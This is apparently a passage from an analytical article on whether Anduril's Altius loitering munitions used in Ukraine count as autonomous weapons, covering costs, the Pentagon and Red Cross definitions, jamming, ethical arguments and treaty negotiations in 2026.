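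Low cost and large numbers matter in this war. Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the one million drones deployed to the front that year were Ukrainian-made, Reuters reported. Three hundred Altius drones, had they all arrived that year, would have made up less than 1 percent of the remaining 40,000 or so foreign ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the million were presumably small quadcopters that fly a few kilometres, and nobody would use an Altius for that.

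The Hornet, an American loitering munition, is a fairer comparison because its range of more than 200 km puts it in the same class as the armed Altius. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, which was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in about three months of 2026, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). That is around 110 a day, slightly more than the total number of Altius drones that Reuters' sources counted for 2023. Perennial Autonomy has also sent Ukraine tens of thousands of its smaller Bumblebee drones, according to a source close to the company quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026).

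Timing partly explains the Altius's small role, but foreign manufacture does not. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* dates the Hornet's first use in Ukraine to spring 2025, so its makers could learn from three years of other people's failures. According to Rozouvan's source, most Hornet strikes used AI guidance, which should help against jamming. But the figure of 10,000 is the number of drones used, not the number that hit their targets. A late start does not guarantee success either. DW describes reports that the HX-2, an AI-equipped attack drone from the German company Helsing, often crashed soon after take-off and seldom hit its target when Ukrainian soldiers tested it in 2025. Helsing rejected the reports.

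Price probably explains more. A Hornet costs about $5,000 and carries 5 kg of explosives, according to *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026). Taiwan bought 291 Altius-600Ms in a $300 million package, according to The Bitcoin Pulse. That works out at about $1 million each, which is a rough ceiling because the package presumably covers launchers, training and support. The drone alone must cost much less. The British order for Ukraine, which also included launchers and spare parts, was worth about $40 million, enough to buy 8,000 Hornets.

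## Are they autonomous weapons?

The Ghost is not an autonomous weapon, because it is unarmed. The Altius is armed, but it is not an autonomous weapon either if crews use it as Anduril describes, with a person choosing each target. It would become one if a crew let its software choose targets, and the only difference could be a setting that outsiders cannot see.

### The definitions

US forces use the definition in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The system still counts as autonomous if a human is "on the loop", meaning that a person is watching and can stop the attack.

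A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only an individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The group has to be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks. A drone ordered to attack "any tank of this model" would be choosing its own targets, because the order gives only a class of target. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still search for targets, suggest them, time the shot and steer the final dive.

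The directive bans neither kind. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

The 2023 text still seems to be in force, though a replacement is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he signed the memorandum on 5 June and gives the deadline as 3 September. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

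The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly defined autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After launch, such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats the two definitions as variations on one view, and notes that this view is broad enough to cover mundane weapons that have existed for decades. People still disagree about particular weapons, partly because the classification depends so heavily on one word. Heather Roff, a research scientist quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked of the Pentagon's definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

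### Three cases

| Case | Pentagon directive | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed Ghost | Not covered | Not a weapon |
| An Altius-M sent at a target a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| An Altius-M that picks its own target in an area | Autonomous, even if a person can stop it | Autonomous |

The Ghost's classification in the table is less clear than it appears. A Ghost can find a vehicle and report its position to people who then fire at it. If those people simply approve the targets its software proposes, much of the target selection has taken place on an aircraft that the rules don't cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

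Jamming blurs the line between the two Altius cases. Suppose a soldier picks out one vehicle 100 km away and the drone has to recognise it on arrival. The directive treats such a weapon as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. That depends on the drone knowing where it is. If it has to search the whole circle in which its target might lie, then

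expected number of other vehicles = density × π × (position error)²

If there were one similar vehicle per two square kilometres (an invented figure), a position error of 100 m would mean an average of about 0.02 other vehicles in a circle of that radius. With an error of 1 km, the average would be about 1.6, so the software would usually have to pick between several vehicles. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what it is *intended* to do, but in practice the software would be choosing the target.

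As a safeguard, the directive requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area to break it off or get further input from the operator. An Altius with a jammed link cannot get that input, so it would have to break off the attack, a serious drawback in a war where links fail so often. The directive applies to the American armed forces, however, and Ukraine can set its own rules.

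An Altius that picks its own target might be sent to attack any air-defence radar inside an area marked on a map. If the crew had to approve each strike, the same flight would be semi-autonomous. The two flights would look the same from the ground, and so would the wreckage. In Anduril's 2024 demonstration with jet drones, planners could choose before take-off whether the aircraft would need permission. Anduril has not disclosed whether the Altius drones in Ukraine have a similar option.

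American weapons reviews could in principle have shown whether the Altius has an autonomous mode, but the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have been reviewed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported this, and DefenseScoop found the Pentagon still largely silent in 2026. Most weapons with an autonomous mode, including those that also have a semi-autonomous one, need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives this requirement for urgent need. Transfers to other countries follow separate procedures.

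### What Britain thought it was buying

In its March 2025 announcement, the UK government described the Altius-600M and 700M as "designed to monitor an area before striking targets that enter it". Read literally, this describes an autonomous weapon, because the crew picks the area and whatever enters it triggers the strike. However, Anduril advertises "man-in-the-loop" targeting for the 700M and says the operator keeps decisive control of the attack.

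The two descriptions could both be true, but neither is strong evidence of whether the weapons are autonomous. The British sentence leaves out who decides to strike, and it reads like a press officer's explanation of what a loitering munition is. It would be just as accurate if an operator watched the area on a screen and gave the order. Anduril's wording addresses the question directly, but the company has an obvious interest in giving a reassuring answer.

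There seems to be no public evidence that an Altius has chosen its own target in Ukraine. Neither Reuters' investigation nor the statements from Anduril and the British government describe such a case. Judging by dev.ua's headline, Luckey seems to have called the company's products "autonomous weapons" in a 2025 post, but people in the industry often use "autonomous" for any machine that steers itself. The lack of evidence proves little, because Ukraine keeps such details secret and an outsider could hardly recognise such a case anyway.

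TurDef's report that the SBU's drones lost their connections is slightly more informative. Losing the connection would have been much less of a problem for a drone that could reliably find a target by itself. The SBU's drones probably couldn't do that, or their crews didn't trust them to.

### Is a smarter weapon a more moral one?

Luckey defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with cruder ones. On CBS's 60 Minutes in May 2025, he said there was no moral high ground in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor, and that the choice was between smart weapons and dumb ones. In December 2025 he told Fox News there was "no moral high ground" in using inferior technology for life-and-death decisions.

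Luckey has also promised to keep a human in the loop. The promise is consistent with his other statements if it describes what Anduril sells today and they describe what a military should be free to use. But modest technical progress would bring them into conflict. Once software became better than soldiers at telling a bus from a tank, his argument that there is nothing moral about using inferior technology would also apply to insisting on a human in the loop.

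Comparing an Altius with a mine also makes autonomy easier to defend. A mine stays where somebody put it, while an Altius can fly more than 100 km and then search for a target. The usual alternative to an Altius that decides for itself is one that needs a soldier's approval to attack, and that version is no less sophisticated.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that machines should inform decisions to fire but soldiers should make them. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one spot, so he authorised them to fire. It was the wrong spot, and two Rangers were wounded. This is an odd example for his argument, since the mistake was human, and he grants that AI might have caught the contradiction in time.

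Ramos is more persuasive about a weapon's surroundings. In a ruined street, a soldier has to judge whether a crouching child is hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that software matching patterns of pixels cannot infer intent, however much data it has. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as on the open ocean. Britain bought its Altius drones for use in the Black Sea, which is more like the open ocean than a ruined street, although merchant ships sail there too.

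Luckey's argument is strongest when jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, because the only choices then are to let the software decide or to abandon the attack. But his argument also requires the weapon to identify targets reliably in those conditions, and nobody has shown that an Altius can tell a bus from a tank near a Russian jammer. Its perfect scores in Utah and Taiwan came from test ranges where nobody reported any jamming.

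### How much control does the operator really have?

Schimpf instead emphasizes making human decision-makers more accountable, presumably because software can record what an operator saw, its own recommendations and who approved the strike. That would be an improvement on artillery, where it can be hard to work out afterwards why a crew fired at a particular spot.

A record of who pressed the button does not show whether that person used good judgement. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, argue that human control over loitering munitions may already be "more nominal than meaningful". They catalogued the automated functions of 24 loitering munitions and studied how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

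Manufacturers present most of these weapons as human-in-the-loop, meaning that an operator approves a target the system has proposed, monitors the flight over a two-way link and can call off the strike. For that reason, Bode and Watts do not simply class them as autonomous weapons. They contrast them with the Harpy, an Israeli drone built to attack air defences, which many people do class as autonomous. They worry that operators increasingly rely on what the sensors show them while the weapons operate over wider areas for longer, and that armies are quietly coming to accept this standard of control.

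The best reply is that a loitering munition can give its operator more control than older weapons do. An operator with a working link can watch a target for some time and call off the strike, which is impossible once an artillery shell has been fired. Bode and Watts also acknowledge that public data contain little information about the quality of control in practice, so they cannot measure how much it has declined, and their argument is strongest as a warning about design and precedent.

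The case for calling them autonomous weapons is stronger under jamming, because the operator needs the same radio link to approve a strike, monitor the flight and call it off. One jammer can block all three. Jamming also weakens the accountability Schimpf describes. If the link drops before the drone picks out its target, the operator's record won't include that choice, and any record on board will probably be destroyed with the drone.

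### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition it helped to found, want a new international treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. They doubt that a machine can tell civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and they fear that nobody would be held accountable for its mistakes.

Critics don't trust national policy to regulate autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, written with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could even make these weapons easier to develop. That is plausible, since experts told Breaking Defense that the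 revision clarified the approval process without adding major new limits.

Bode and Watts also call for a binding treaty with more detailed rules. They would require a person to assess each target in real time, limit how long and how far such weapons can search, ban machine learning from their targeting functions, and keep autonomous ones out of populated areas.

One objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector could examine an Altius and still not know how its crew had set it on the day of a strike, and an army could change the software overnight. Treaty supporters can reply that the laws of war already depend on facts that outsiders can't easily establish, such as what a commander knew when giving an order.

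Jamming strengthens the case for a treaty against letting software choose targets, but also makes one harder to get. Every lost link gives an army a reason to let the software complete the attack, so a voluntary promise of human control is likely to weaken just when it matters. A country under attack may refuse to give up that option for the same reason. CSIS attributes a large gain in hits to autonomous navigation, which does not require software to choose the target. A treaty could preserve that gain, though it would rule out some attacks in which the drone arrives without a link and finds more than one possible target.

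### The disputes of 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic quarrelled openly over who should set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation normally meant for firms from hostile countries. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic planned to sue but was still talking to the Pentagon, and that OpenAI and xAI had made their own deals to supply it.

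The quarrel was about general-purpose AI models, and Angelo's account doesn't connect them to the Ghost or the Altius. Luckey took a side in the quarrel, telling the New York Post that these decisions should be "in the hands of the people", meaning elected leaders, and that companies that go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with are heading for a "corporatocracy".

This makes Luckey's promise of a human in the loop harder to rely on. American policy doesn't require one, and if suppliers shouldn't impose limits, Anduril can keep the promise only as long as its customers want it to. Luckey could fairly answer that he was talking mostly about whom a company may sell to, and that Anduril can still build in a safeguard its customers accept.

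Trump's June memorandum moved policy towards Luckey's view. Under it, national security agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. Some in Congress pushed the other way, including Senator Mark Kelly, who added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

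On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

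Before the meeting, the Red Cross had said binding rules were urgently needed. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the deal fell far short of what many humanitarian organisations had hoped for, though negotiators told NPR it was better than nothing.

A treaty would bind Ukraine and Russia only if they joined it. A ban on weapons that can choose their own targets would cover the Altius if its software has such a mode, even if nobody ever switched it on. If the treaty banned only the use of that capability, it would cover just the flights on which operators turned that mode on, and outsiders would struggle to identify them.
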